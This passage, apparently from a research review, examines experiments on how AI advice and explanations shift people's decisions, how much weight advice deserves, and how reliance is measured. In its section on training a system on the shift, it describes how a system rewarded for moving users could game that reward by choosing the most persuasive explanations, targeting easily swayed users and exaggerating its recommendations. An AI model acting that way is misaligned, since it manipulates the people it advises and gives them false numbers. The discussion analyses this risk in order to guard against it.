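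Researchers can use response times or eye movements to measure effort, but these can also mislead. In the nurse-scheduling experiment, explanations led people to look more at the explanations and less at the shift plan, which they would have needed to examine to check the advice. Acceptance did not change significantly. More time spent reading an explanation is therefore not evidence of more checking. A better approach is to keep the advice the same and vary how easy it is to check, for example by putting the relevant evidence on the same screen for some participants and several clicks away for others.

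Participants may also try to please the experimenter. When they answer a question, see an AI's answer and are then asked the same question again, they can easily infer that they ought to change their minds. This effect shows up when people move towards advice they have no reason to believe. Paying participants for accuracy discourages it, and a neutral cover story makes it harder to guess what the researcher hopes to find.

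Wolczynski and colleagues described selective advice in favourable terms in their instructions, which could itself have raised acceptance. If it had, a difference between the two groups should have appeared before anyone experienced withheld advice. They compared self-perceived experts in the groups at that stage and found no significant difference in acceptance (p = 0.784). But this check is only weakly reassuring, because there were few observations. Given the published standard error, the odds of acceptance in the group that would experience withheld advice could have been anywhere from about 0.4 to almost 4 times those in the other group.

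Expectations can change performance even when participants aren't trying to please anyone. *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), describes research in which people did better merely because they believed an AI was assisting them. Welsch, one of the researchers, suspects that many earlier studies were biased in favour of AI for this reason. Researchers could measure the effect of expectation by including a group with a sham AI, which participants believe is helping but which does nothing.

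Higher stakes can increase or decrease reliance on advice. Harvey and Fischer's experienced judges took more advice on the most important judgments. But Tsuchiya and Baba's participants switched to a single AI's answer on 54% of disagreements about income and only 33% of those about reoffending. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that people relied more on themselves because predicting reoffending is a serious matter. The tasks also differed in other ways, so only an experiment that varies the stakes within one task can show whether stakes caused the difference.

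In the last three of their five experiments, which had 3,132 participants in total, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*) asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let people decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the language model almost always got wrong, so following its advice could not be a sensible way of saving effort.

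In the first experiment, people said "I don't know" or otherwise declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask for its advice. A repeat with prerecorded wrong answers gave 44% and 3%. The later experiments also compared people who had nothing at stake with people who gained ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one:

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
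|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: advice on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: advice on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: advice on request, frequent reminders of the stakes | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: advice on request, frequent reminders of the stakes | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

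People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Wrong answers to questions they couldn't have answered alone would not have lowered the number of correct answers, so some people must have followed the AI when they could have answered correctly without it. People with access to the AI were also more confident. In the second experiment, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

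Money made people more careful with the AI but did not restore their willingness to admit ignorance. In the third experiment, people asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake and on 5.3 when it was not. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of stakes on "I don't know" answers, but none of the three experiments supported this. In the fourth experiment, their figures show that correct answers rose from 7% to 14% among people with AI, although one sentence in their account attributes the gain to people without AI.

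The stakes were only ten cents a question, and nobody knows whether the effect would be as strong with an AI that is usually right. But the finding shows a problem with the usual response-shift design, which rarely lets participants answer "I don't know". A participant with no idea of the answer has to guess, and her later switch to the AI's answer looks like a change of belief. Offering "I don't know" at both stages would separate people who changed their minds from people who had no view to begin with.

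Conformity becomes possible when several AIs advise at once. Tsuchiya and Baba compared cases in which all three models on a panel agreed with cases in which they split two to one:

| Task | Switched to the majority: all agreed | Switched to the majority: split | Kept a correct first answer: all agreed | Kept a correct first answer: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
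| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting model cut switching by about half, and people were much more likely to keep a correct answer when the majority against them was wrong. This looks like social pressure, and some participants described it that way. One wrote, "When the AI panels formed a majority, I felt I had to go along."

However, agreement is also evidence. Each model was right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, a unanimous panel would be right 93% of the time (0.343/(0.343 + 0.027)), and a two-to-one majority only 70%. Rational people would therefore follow a unanimous panel more often, and would give up more of their own correct answers on the rare occasions when it was wrong. The models had learned from the same data, so the real difference was probably smaller, but participants could not know by how much.

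The questionnaire gives little evidence that pressure made participants switch. Those who saw three models rated the pressure they felt between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, depending on the task. People who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of nine combinations of task and panel size, which could easily be chance. The experiment also did not control whether the models agreed, and they may have agreed more on easy cases.

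A better test would show people three matching answers and tell some of them that the answers came from copies of one model. Copies add no information, so if those people still switched more often than people shown a single answer, that would point to pressure or repetition.

### Crossing accuracy with explanation content

A single shift score combines all these influences. A researcher can begin to separate those that involve the explanation by varying both whether the AI is right and whether the explanation contains useful information. The table uses invented switch fractions to show what three accounts predict. In this example, people who see no explanation switch on half of their disagreements with the AI, whether it is right or wrong.

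| Account | Placebo, AI right | Placebo, AI wrong | Real explanation, AI right | Real explanation, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any explanation reassures people | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The content persuades but does not help people judge | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| The content helps people judge | 50% | 50% | 80% | 40% |

If the AI is right in half of the disagreements, the real explanation raises the average switch fraction from 50% to 60% under every account. Researchers need a placebo explanation to tell whether people are responding to the mere presence of an explanation, and separate switch fractions for right and wrong advice to tell whether the content helps people judge.

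In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of people's decisions that followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% (p = 0.007). People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. The paper rejects the conclusion that explanations helped people recognise good advice. People may have followed the AI slightly more often whether it was right or wrong, with the change too small to detect when it was wrong. Showing that explanations improved people's judgment would require evidence that the effect differed between right and wrong advice. Even then, without a placebo, the increase for correct advice could come from the mere presence of an explanation.

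Shafti and colleagues tested a good and a poor AI, each with matched and mismatched explanations. The mismatched charts carried real information from another model, so they were not placebos, and each participant saw only the good AI or only the poor one. A stronger design would have a single AI give every participant both right and wrong recommendations.

Crossing the two factors still leaves many causes entangled. A wish to please the experimenter would probably raise switching in every cell, as would a general liking for algorithms. These causes need controls of their own:

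| Factor | Trace in the data | Control that helps to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment to the first answer | Less reliance when people answer before seeing advice | Show some people the advice immediately; start others from a stranger's answer |
| Confidence | Larger shifts on cases where the person felt unsure | Ask about confidence before the advice |
| Expertise | Smaller shifts among people with greater real or perceived skill | Measure skill and self-rating separately |
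| Algorithm aversion or appreciation | Weight changes with the adviser's label | Give the same advice under human and AI labels |
| Experience of errors | Shift falls after a visible mistake | Vary when, or whether, people see the mistake |
| Automation bias | People follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence | Include wrong advice that people can check |
| Presence of an explanation | A placebo increases the shift | Compare a placebo with no explanation |
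| Fluency and length | More switching to right and wrong advice alike | Give the same reasons in different wording |
| Agreement with the person's reasons | Shift varies with the overlap in reasons | Record people's reasons before the advice |
| Effort | Less checking, or less use of advice over time | Vary how hard it is to check the advice |
| Wish to please the experimenter | Movement towards advice that people have no reason to believe | Use neutral instructions and pay for accuracy |
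| Stakes | Reliance changes with the cost of an error | Assign payments at random and allow "I don't know" |
| Conformity | More switching when several AIs agree | Compare independent models with copies of one model |

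## Is a larger shift a better result?

A shift improves a decision only if it brings the person closer to the right answer. How far they should shift depends on their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy, and whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. For numerical predictions, a short calculation gives the best size for the shift.

### How much weight does an AI deserve?

Suppose that a participant's errors average zero and have variance H, that the AI's errors average zero and have variance A, and that the two sets of errors are unrelated. If she gives the AI's recommendation a weight of w, her final response has an expected squared error of

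(1 − w)²H + w²A.

As w rises, her own errors matter less and the AI's matter more. The total is smallest where its derivative, −2(1 − w)H + 2wA, equals zero, so the ideal weight is

w = H / (H + A).

The two AIs in the grade experiment had errors of 2.90 and 4.1 points. Shafti and colleagues do not give the participants' average error as a number. If it was 4.0 points, which fits their remark that the poor AI was at best comparable to most people, the ideal weight is 16/(16 + 8.41), or 0.66, for the good AI and 16/(16 + 16.81), or 0.49, for the poor one.

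The participant should therefore still give about half the weight to an AI slightly less accurate than she is, because some of its errors cancel hers. The next table shows the final error at different weights and adds a hypothetical third AI with an error of 8.0.

| Weight given to the AI | Good AI (2.90) | Poor AI (4.1) | Very poor AI (8.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.3 | 2.93 | 3.06 | 3.69 |
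| 0.5 | 2.47 | 2.86 | 4.47 |
| 0.7 | 2.36 | 3.11 | 5.73 |
| 1 | 2.90 | 4.10 | 8.00 |

In each column, a larger shift helps up to a point and then does harm. Any weight below twice the ideal is better than ignoring the AI. For the very poor AI, the ideal weight is 0.2, so a weight of 0.3 still helps, but a weight of 0.5 makes the participant's answers worse than they were without the AI.

These figures are too optimistic for the grade task, because the participant and the AI see the same facts and will often be wrong together. If their errors have covariance C, the ideal weight becomes

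w = (H − C) / (H + A − 2C).

Neither the participant nor the AI can predict that a pupil will fall ill before the test. Suppose all of the good AI's errors are of this kind, so that its whole error variance of 8.41 is also part of the participant's. The ideal weight is then (16 − 8.41)/(16 + 8.41 − 16.82) = 1, because the AI already makes the best possible use of the same facts and she has nothing to add. If the poor AI shares the same unpredictable part and its other errors are unrelated to hers, its ideal weight is 0.47, almost the same as before, but giving it that weight reduces her error only from 4.0 to 3.5.

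Shafti and colleagues end by saying that people can misplace their trust in recommendations. That can happen, but a shift towards the poor AI does not prove it. Participants relied on the poor AI too much only if they gave it more than about half the weight, and the paper reports no weights.

### Do experts weigh an AI correctly?

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared how 227 professional radiologists updated their estimates with how they ideally would have. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients and estimated the probability of various diseases. They saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both.

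The researchers studied updating using only cases that the same radiologist had read both with and without the AI. In one version of the experiment, at least two weeks passed between readings of the same patient, to make the earlier answer harder to remember. In another, the reading with the AI always came second. Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

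The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the radiologists' estimates moved towards its predictions, but their accuracy did not improve on average. It rose when the AI was confident and fell when the AI was uncertain. The AI also improved accuracy when the radiologists were unsure of a case and reduced it when they were confident. Giving radiologists the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy.

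If people used information perfectly, an extra prediction could never make them worse on average, because they could ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image.

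In an invented example of the second mistake, half of the patients in a group have a disease, and a faint shadow on the X-ray raises the probability to 80%. The radiologist notices the shadow and says 80%. The AI detects the same shadow and also gives 80%. She has learned nothing new about the patient, so she should stay at 80%. If she treats the prediction as separate evidence, she counts the shadow twice, multiplying her odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to get 16 to 1, and raises her estimate to 94%.

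Automation neglect would reduce this error. If she gave the AI's evidence half its proper weight in log odds, she would reach odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. In the paper's model, automation neglect alone can only waste some of the benefit of an AI's prediction, but ignoring the overlap can make the prediction harmful. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also finds mathematically that an informative AI can worsen decisions when people treat overlapping information as independent. So encouraging the radiologists to shift further would correct their automation neglect but could worsen the error from ignoring the overlap.

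It is less certain that these two mistakes describe how people actually update. A more recent experiment casts doubt on the type of model that Agarwal and colleagues used in their paper, first released in 2023. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to estimate the probability that the person in each of a series of face photographs was over 21. Participants then received an AI's assessment, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimates. The experiment produced 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the advice.

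Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, such advice should move undecided people most. If an AI is right 80% of the time for both age groups and answers "over 21", someone who thought that was 50% likely should move to 80%, while someone who thought it was 5% likely should move only to about 17%. Participants instead moved most when the AI contradicted a confident estimate, less when they were undecided, and hardly at all when it agreed with a confident estimate. A model of the kind fitted to the radiologists predicts the wrong pattern here, and two alternative models fitted the average responses better.

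The experiments differ in ways that could matter. The radiologists were experts who saw numerical probabilities, while Kovach and colleagues gave lay people a verbal label. The finding that the AI failed to improve the radiologists' accuracy does not depend on any model of how they updated their judgments, but the explanation, automation neglect, does. Automation neglect is therefore best read as a summary of the radiologists' answers, which other processes could have produced.

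Kovach and colleagues also point out that there is no single correct update for a person who does not know how often the AI is right. A researcher can calculate the ideal weight to give the AI's prediction from hundreds of past predictions that the participant has never seen. A participant who gives it less weight than that may still have made sensible use of what she knew. In this experiment, though, about half of the participants received details of the AI's training and accuracy, and they updated in the same three ways as the rest.

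### Counting good and bad changes of mind

When people choose between options, researchers can separate the changes of mind that help from those that hurt. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two rates for this:

- **Relative AI reliance:** among cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she changed to the right answer.
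- **Relative self-reliance:** among cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would both be 100% for someone who could always tell good advice from bad. Low relative AI reliance means underreliance on the AI, and low relative self-reliance means overreliance.

Suppose a participant makes 100 choices between two options and gets 70 right on her own. She then receives advice from one of three AI systems. Each system also gets 70 right. It disagrees with her on 40 cases and is right on 20 of them. They agree on the other 60 cases, and 50 of those shared answers are correct.

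| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right (out of 20) | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong (out of 20) | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Switch fraction | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| Correct final answers | 82 | 66 | 76 |

Systems A and B have the same accuracy and change her mind equally often, but A raises her score by 12 and B lowers it by 4. System C changes her mind half as often as B and leaves her with ten more correct answers.

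Schemmer and colleagues measured the two rates in an experiment in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant classified 16 reviews, saw an AI's verdict on each one and could then change their answer. About half of them also saw highlighting on the words that LIME had identified as influential.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
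| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Relative AI reliance rose with borderline significance (p = 0.05), and relative self-reliance fell, but not significantly (p = 0.54). The published test implies a 95% confidence interval for the change in self-reliance from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5, so self-reliance could have fallen by as much as AI reliance rose. Schemmer and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that the highlighting did more than make people follow the AI more often, on the grounds that this alone would have lowered self-reliance significantly. Accuracy is better evidence for their conclusion, since it rose by 2.5 points with highlighting and fell by 1.6 without it, a significant difference (p = 0.02).

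Whether switching helped also depended on how the researchers chose the reviews. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but they selected reviews so that it was right on only half. Suppose the AI had performed at its normal accuracy, people had switched at the same rates, and their own answers had been right 55% of the time, whether or not the AI was right. Switching, which brought no benefit in the experiment, would then have raised accuracy by roughly 9 points without highlighting and 13 points with it.

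### Bad luck and bad judgment

Counting errors this way can count sensible decisions as overreliance. If an AI is right 90% of the time and nothing about a case suggests a problem, it is sensible to follow the AI, even though it will be wrong one time in ten. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who chooses between the person's first answer and the AI's. This decision-maker sees the same information as the person and knows how likely each answer is to be right, but can't foresee the outcome.

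Their method begins with two scores. The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always keeping the first answer, whichever is higher. In the example above, it is 70. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. If the cases contain enough clues to identify every mistake, she picks the right answer in all 40 disagreements and scores 90. The difference of 20 is the most that combining the two sources can add.

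Guo and colleagues then ask how well the ideal decision-maker would do if she had to follow the AI as often as the real person did. This splits the real person's shortfall into two parts:

- reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's switch fraction) / (benchmark − baseline)
- discrimination loss = (best score at the person's switch fraction − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from switching too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss from switching on the wrong cases. With systems A and B, the participant switches on half of the disagreements, as the ideal decision-maker would, so her reliance loss is zero. Her discrimination loss is (90 − 82)/20, or 0.4, with A and (90 − 66)/20, or 1.2, with B. With system C, she switches only ten times. Ten perfectly chosen switches would score 80, so her reliance loss is 0.5 and her discrimination loss is 0.2.

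The distinction affects what a designer should try to fix. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help, and explanations appeared to make them rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and agreed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance much more. Making people generally more sceptical would therefore hardly have helped. They needed information that showed when the AI was likely to fail, but Guo and colleagues note that the explanation methods LIME and SHAP describe only how a model reaches its predictions.

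The benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is different. Treating each case as unique makes the ideal decision-maker seem almost perfect, because the analysis can match each set of facts to the outcome that actually followed. Grouping similar cases avoids this but discards detail, so it underestimates how well she could do. Guo and colleagues use the two methods as upper and lower bounds on the benchmark.

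All of these measures use the person's first answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, study the case where the AI's advice is on the screen from the start and no first answer is recorded. If an AI gets seven of ten decisions right and a person follows seven of its recommendations, her accuracy could be anything from 40% to 100%, depending on which three she rejects. They add that accuracy alone can also mislead, because an explanation may raise it by making people follow a good AI more often, without helping them spot its mistakes.

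Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found only 22 peer-reviewed experiments since 2018 that measured it by what people did, and these used several competing definitions. Twenty of the 22 tested novices.

### When nobody knows the right answer

A researcher can calculate a shift from two answers alone, but any measure of appropriate reliance also requires the correct answer, or at least an agreed way to score the decision.

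Agreeing on a score can be difficult even when the facts are clear. Suppose that an AI leads doctors to miss 5 fewer cancers and order 30 more unnecessary biopsies. This shift is an improvement only if a missed cancer is more than six times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and the doctors' answers don't show whether it is.

Some decisions have no agreed standard for judging them. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, warn that overreliance is harder to detect when people ask a language model for life advice, creative choices or ethical judgments. An experiment can show that a chatbot changed someone's mind about leaving a job, but without an agreed standard it can't show whether the advice was good.

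### Training a system on the shift

Shafti and colleagues hoped that a learning algorithm could use the shift to adjust explanations, a proposal they call "gradient-based learning of trust". Engineers mostly design explanations by hand and test them on users late in a project. Because the shift is available as soon as someone answers, an algorithm could try different presentations, record how far each one moved the user, and adjust. It might learn that one person responds to charts and another to examples.

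They also warn that users might place blind trust in a system that "has optimised itself to influence the user's trust", beyond what its accuracy justifies. They leave open whether the system should make the shift as large as possible or aim for some target.

An algorithm that maximised the shift would select whatever presentation persuaded people most. In the earlier example, system A changed the participant's mind in 20 of 40 disagreements and raised her score to 82. Suppose a more fluent explanation changed her mind in 36 of them, 18 when the AI was right and 18 when it was wrong. Her score would drop back to 70, the same as she scored alone, but the algorithm would still select the new explanation because it produced a larger shift.

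Explanations can move people towards an AI's advice whether it is right or wrong. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to accept correct advice than explanations that only listed features did. Compared with no explanation, they also made people less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong, by 1.0 to 24.6% (95% confidence interval). An algorithm that measured only movement towards the AI would count both changes as improvements.

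Personalisation could make the problem worse. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, people who had never used AI and saw written explanations switched almost as readily to wrong answers as to right ones. An algorithm rewarded for shifts would learn to target these people with written explanations, because their answers are the easiest to change.

If the algorithm could also choose the recommendation, it could produce larger shifts by exaggerating. A participant who starts at 13 and gives advice a weight of 0.3 moves 0.9 points towards a recommendation of 10, but 1.8 points towards a recommendation of 7. Exaggeration might eventually stop working, because some people give extreme advice less weight. But Yaniv's participants also moved towards advice that pointed away from the truth.

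None of these experiments trained a system using the shift as its reward. They show that a system trained this way could increase its reward without helping anyone, though it might or might not learn to do so.

### Rewarding better decisions

A safer reward would be the reduction in error between the first and final responses. If the true grade is 10, a participant who moves from 13 to 12 reduces her squared error from 9 to 4, so the reward is 5. If the true grade is 14, the same one-point shift raises her squared error from 1 to 4, so the reward is −3.

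*Adjust for Trust* describes a goal closer to this one, in that both harmful and helpful changes count. The paper's system offers supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. The hypothesis is that this will reduce underreliance without an equal increase in overreliance, and so make final decisions more accurate.

However, a system can learn from this reward only if the correct answer arrives soon enough, and the reward is much noisier than the shift. If about 2.9 points of a pupil's grade are unpredictable, the reward for a one-point shift varies from pupil to pupil with a standard deviation of about 5.8 squared points, whatever the quality of the explanation. Suppose one style of explanation is better for a particular user by an average of 0.5 squared points per prediction. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level, the system would need about 2,100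 of that user's predictions with each style. It could pool results from many users to find out which explanations help most people, but it could hardly tailor explanations to one person this way.

Rewarding a system for improving a participant's answers also rewards it when she stops thinking about her first answers, because worse first answers leave more room to improve. Occasional cases without AI would show whether her own judgment was declining, provided she had a reason to try her best on them.

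Even a reward based on the accuracy of the final answer could encourage the AI to exaggerate. If the AI estimates a grade of 10 and that estimate deserves a weight of 0.66, the participant who starts at 13 should end at about 11. But she gives advice a weight of only 0.3, so the AI would have to recommend about 6.4 to get her there. Her answer would improve, but she would be acting on a false number, and a colleague who followed the same recommendation in full would be badly misled. To prevent this, designers could require the AI to show its actual estimate and let it learn only how to present it.

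Sometimes the best response shift is zero, as it was for the cases that Agarwal and colleagues assigned to a radiologist alone. They were working out the best way to divide cases between their radiologists and the AI. They assigned most cases to one or the other alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction.

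## Why compare explanation methods by their effect on users?

Anyone who invents an explanation method has to show that it is better than existing ones. Few do this by measuring how its explanations change users' decisions.

Many researchers evaluate explanation methods by computing a score, often one meant to measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the way the model actually works. For example, if a LIME chart shows that absences lowered a pupil's predicted grade more than anything else, then changing the number of absences should change the prediction more than changing the other facts does. A computer can check thousands of charts this way without any participants. Other researchers show explanations to people and ask whether the explanations seem clear, helpful or trustworthy, whereas a response-shift experiment records what people decide.

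Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed a classification of these tests that researchers still use. In an application-grounded test, experts do the real task, such as prescribing a dose. In a human-grounded test, lay people do a simplified task. A functionally grounded test uses a computed score and no people. The scheme describes who takes part and how realistic the task is, but not what the researcher should record. For example, an application-grounded test could record the dose a doctor prescribes or the doctor's answers to a questionnaire, and a different explanation might score best on each.

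### Testing the claim that a method makes

If a company tells a bank that its explanations will help loan officers, the company is claiming that the officers will make better decisions with them. The direct test is to compare the officers' decisions with and without the explanations.

A faithful explanation can easily fail to help its user. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a heatmap that correctly highlights a breast lesion on a mammogram. If the radiologist has already found the lesion, and the heatmap shows nothing about the diagnosis or what to do next, it hasn't helped her. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change that would have altered the prediction. It may correctly tell a loan applicant that she would have been approved if she were ten years younger, but she can't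 act on that information.

If scores and ratings reliably predicted users' decisions, researchers could still use them instead of measuring the decisions directly. That would be much cheaper, because they wouldn't need to recruit hundreds of people for every new method. Several experiments have tested whether scores and ratings reliably predict decisions.

### Do computed scores predict decisions?

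Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested scores for heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's decision. They asked 320 lay people to judge whether a classifier had correctly labeled photographs of everyday objects or dogs. Every participant saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap.

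The researchers then calculated three common scores for the heatmaps from two leading methods. All three measure how well a heatmap overlaps with a box a person drew around the object. The pointing game, for example, checks whether the brightest point falls inside the box. For one method on images of everyday objects, the scores correlated with people's accuracy at 0.15 to 0.22. In every other combination of method and image set, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

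These correlations probably understate the relationship. The published totals work out to roughly two answers for each combination of image and display, so the measured accuracy for any one image is very noisy. Suppose people would accept the correct label 80% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between images. With two answers per image, a true correlation of 0.35 would then appear as about 0.22. Even a correlation of 0.35 would be too weak to justify using a score instead of a test on people.

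The experiment also doesn't show whether the scores work for choosing between methods, which is how developers use them. It compared heatmaps made by the same method, and two methods are too few to test this. Overlap with a human's box is also not the same as faithfulness, because a network may use different features from the ones a person would use (*AttributionLab*, 2023). If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap will highlight the water and score badly.

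Nguyen and colleagues showed that agreement with human intuition is a poor guide to usefulness, but they did not test faithfulness scores. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that researchers often improve these scores without checking whether they are related to any practical benefit. Researchers also measure faithfulness in several ways, and a method can pass one test and fail another. One test scrambles the model's learned values to see whether the explanation changes, another alters the inputs, and a third retrains the model without the inputs that the explanation ranked highest.

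### Do ratings predict decisions?

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested both ratings and a popular substitute task. They showed people 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgments with either photographs of four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

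In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, a proxy task researchers often use to test whether people understand a model. In the second, people judged the fat content themselves while seeing the AI's recommendation, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's decision** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
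| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| **Making their own decision** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred the similar plates when they predicted the AI's decisions in the first experiment, but preferred the list of ingredients when they made their own decisions in the second. A designer who had run only the first experiment would have chosen the explanation that people liked less when making their own decisions. The ratings in the second experiment were also misleading, because people trusted the list more but noticed the AI's errors significantly more often when they saw the plates (p = 0.01).

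Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can judge a plate of food without reading the explanation. The researchers also asked 11 people to think aloud while making their own decisions. Eight preferred the explanations that showed similar plates, as people had in the prediction task, perhaps because thinking aloud made them study the explanations more closely.

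The ratings did reflect the benefit of having an explanation. Adding one to a recommendation raised both trust (from 3.17 to 3.56) and accuracy (from 68% to 74%). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two explanations, but the ratings failed to show which one would help people catch errors.

More recent experiments have found other gaps between what people report and what they do. Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, asked 360 people to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous. After practicing on five mushrooms with SHAP charts, participants were generally satisfied with the explanations. They then saw 20 more mushrooms without charts or predictions, and could either classify each one themselves or hand the decision to the AI. They handed over only 35% of the decisions, although they were wrong on 44.8% of the mushrooms they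 classified themselves and the AI was wrong on about 20%.

This reluctance lowered participants' expected scores. A correct answer earned 15 points, while a wrong one lost 10 points in one group and 25 in the other. At the average error rates, participants who decided for themselves could expect to gain 3.8 points per mushroom in the first group and lose 2.9 in the second. If they had let the AI decide, they could have expected to gain 10 points in the first group and 7 in the second. Yet by the end of the experiment, participants tended to say that they trusted the AI.

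The study by Abbaspour Onari and colleagues suggests that satisfaction with an explanation does not guarantee that people will use the AI when it would help them. The researchers go further and conclude that reported trust and trusting behaviour are substantially different. But they do not test that difference directly, and how often people delegated was significantly related to the trust they reported afterwards (p = 0.035).

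Decisions can also change while ratings stay the same. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three shares, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and ranked them again. For half of the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their circumstances and values. In that group, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the rest. The two groups' ratings of the AI did not differ detectably on any of seven measures, including trust, intelligence and the quality of its answers.

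That experiment tested personalised arguments rather than explanation methods, and the shares had no correct ranking, so it can't show whether the changes were improvements. The result also depends on which questions the researchers asked. Participants who received tailored arguments reported feeling more influenced. But when people used sliders to rate how likely they were to invest in each share, tailored arguments moved the ratings no further towards the AI's recommendation than ordinary ones did. Neither these slider ratings alone nor a questionnaire about trust would have revealed the effect.

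### How often do researchers test explanations on people?

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search a large database of publications.

| Stage of the search | Papers | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned explainable AI or a similar term | 18,254 | 100% |
| Also mentioned human or user testing | 253 | 1.39% |
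| Were on topic | 237 | 1.30% |
| Had tested their method on people | 128 | 0.70% |

Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected a figure of 30 or 40%.

The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7%. A paper reached the second stage only if its title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The published search terms do not include "user study", so the search would have missed papers that used only that phrase. Pičulin and colleagues found 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh's team found. Those 607 would be only 3.3% of 18,254 papers, although the two searches did not cover the same literature.

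Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at only 7%. Reviews of leading conferences have found somewhat higher shares. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It labeled 11% as including user studies and 56% as claiming to test faithfulness. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. An earlier review of 300 conference papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five included an evaluation with users. The estimates differ widely, but all suggest that most papers on explanation methods include no test on people.

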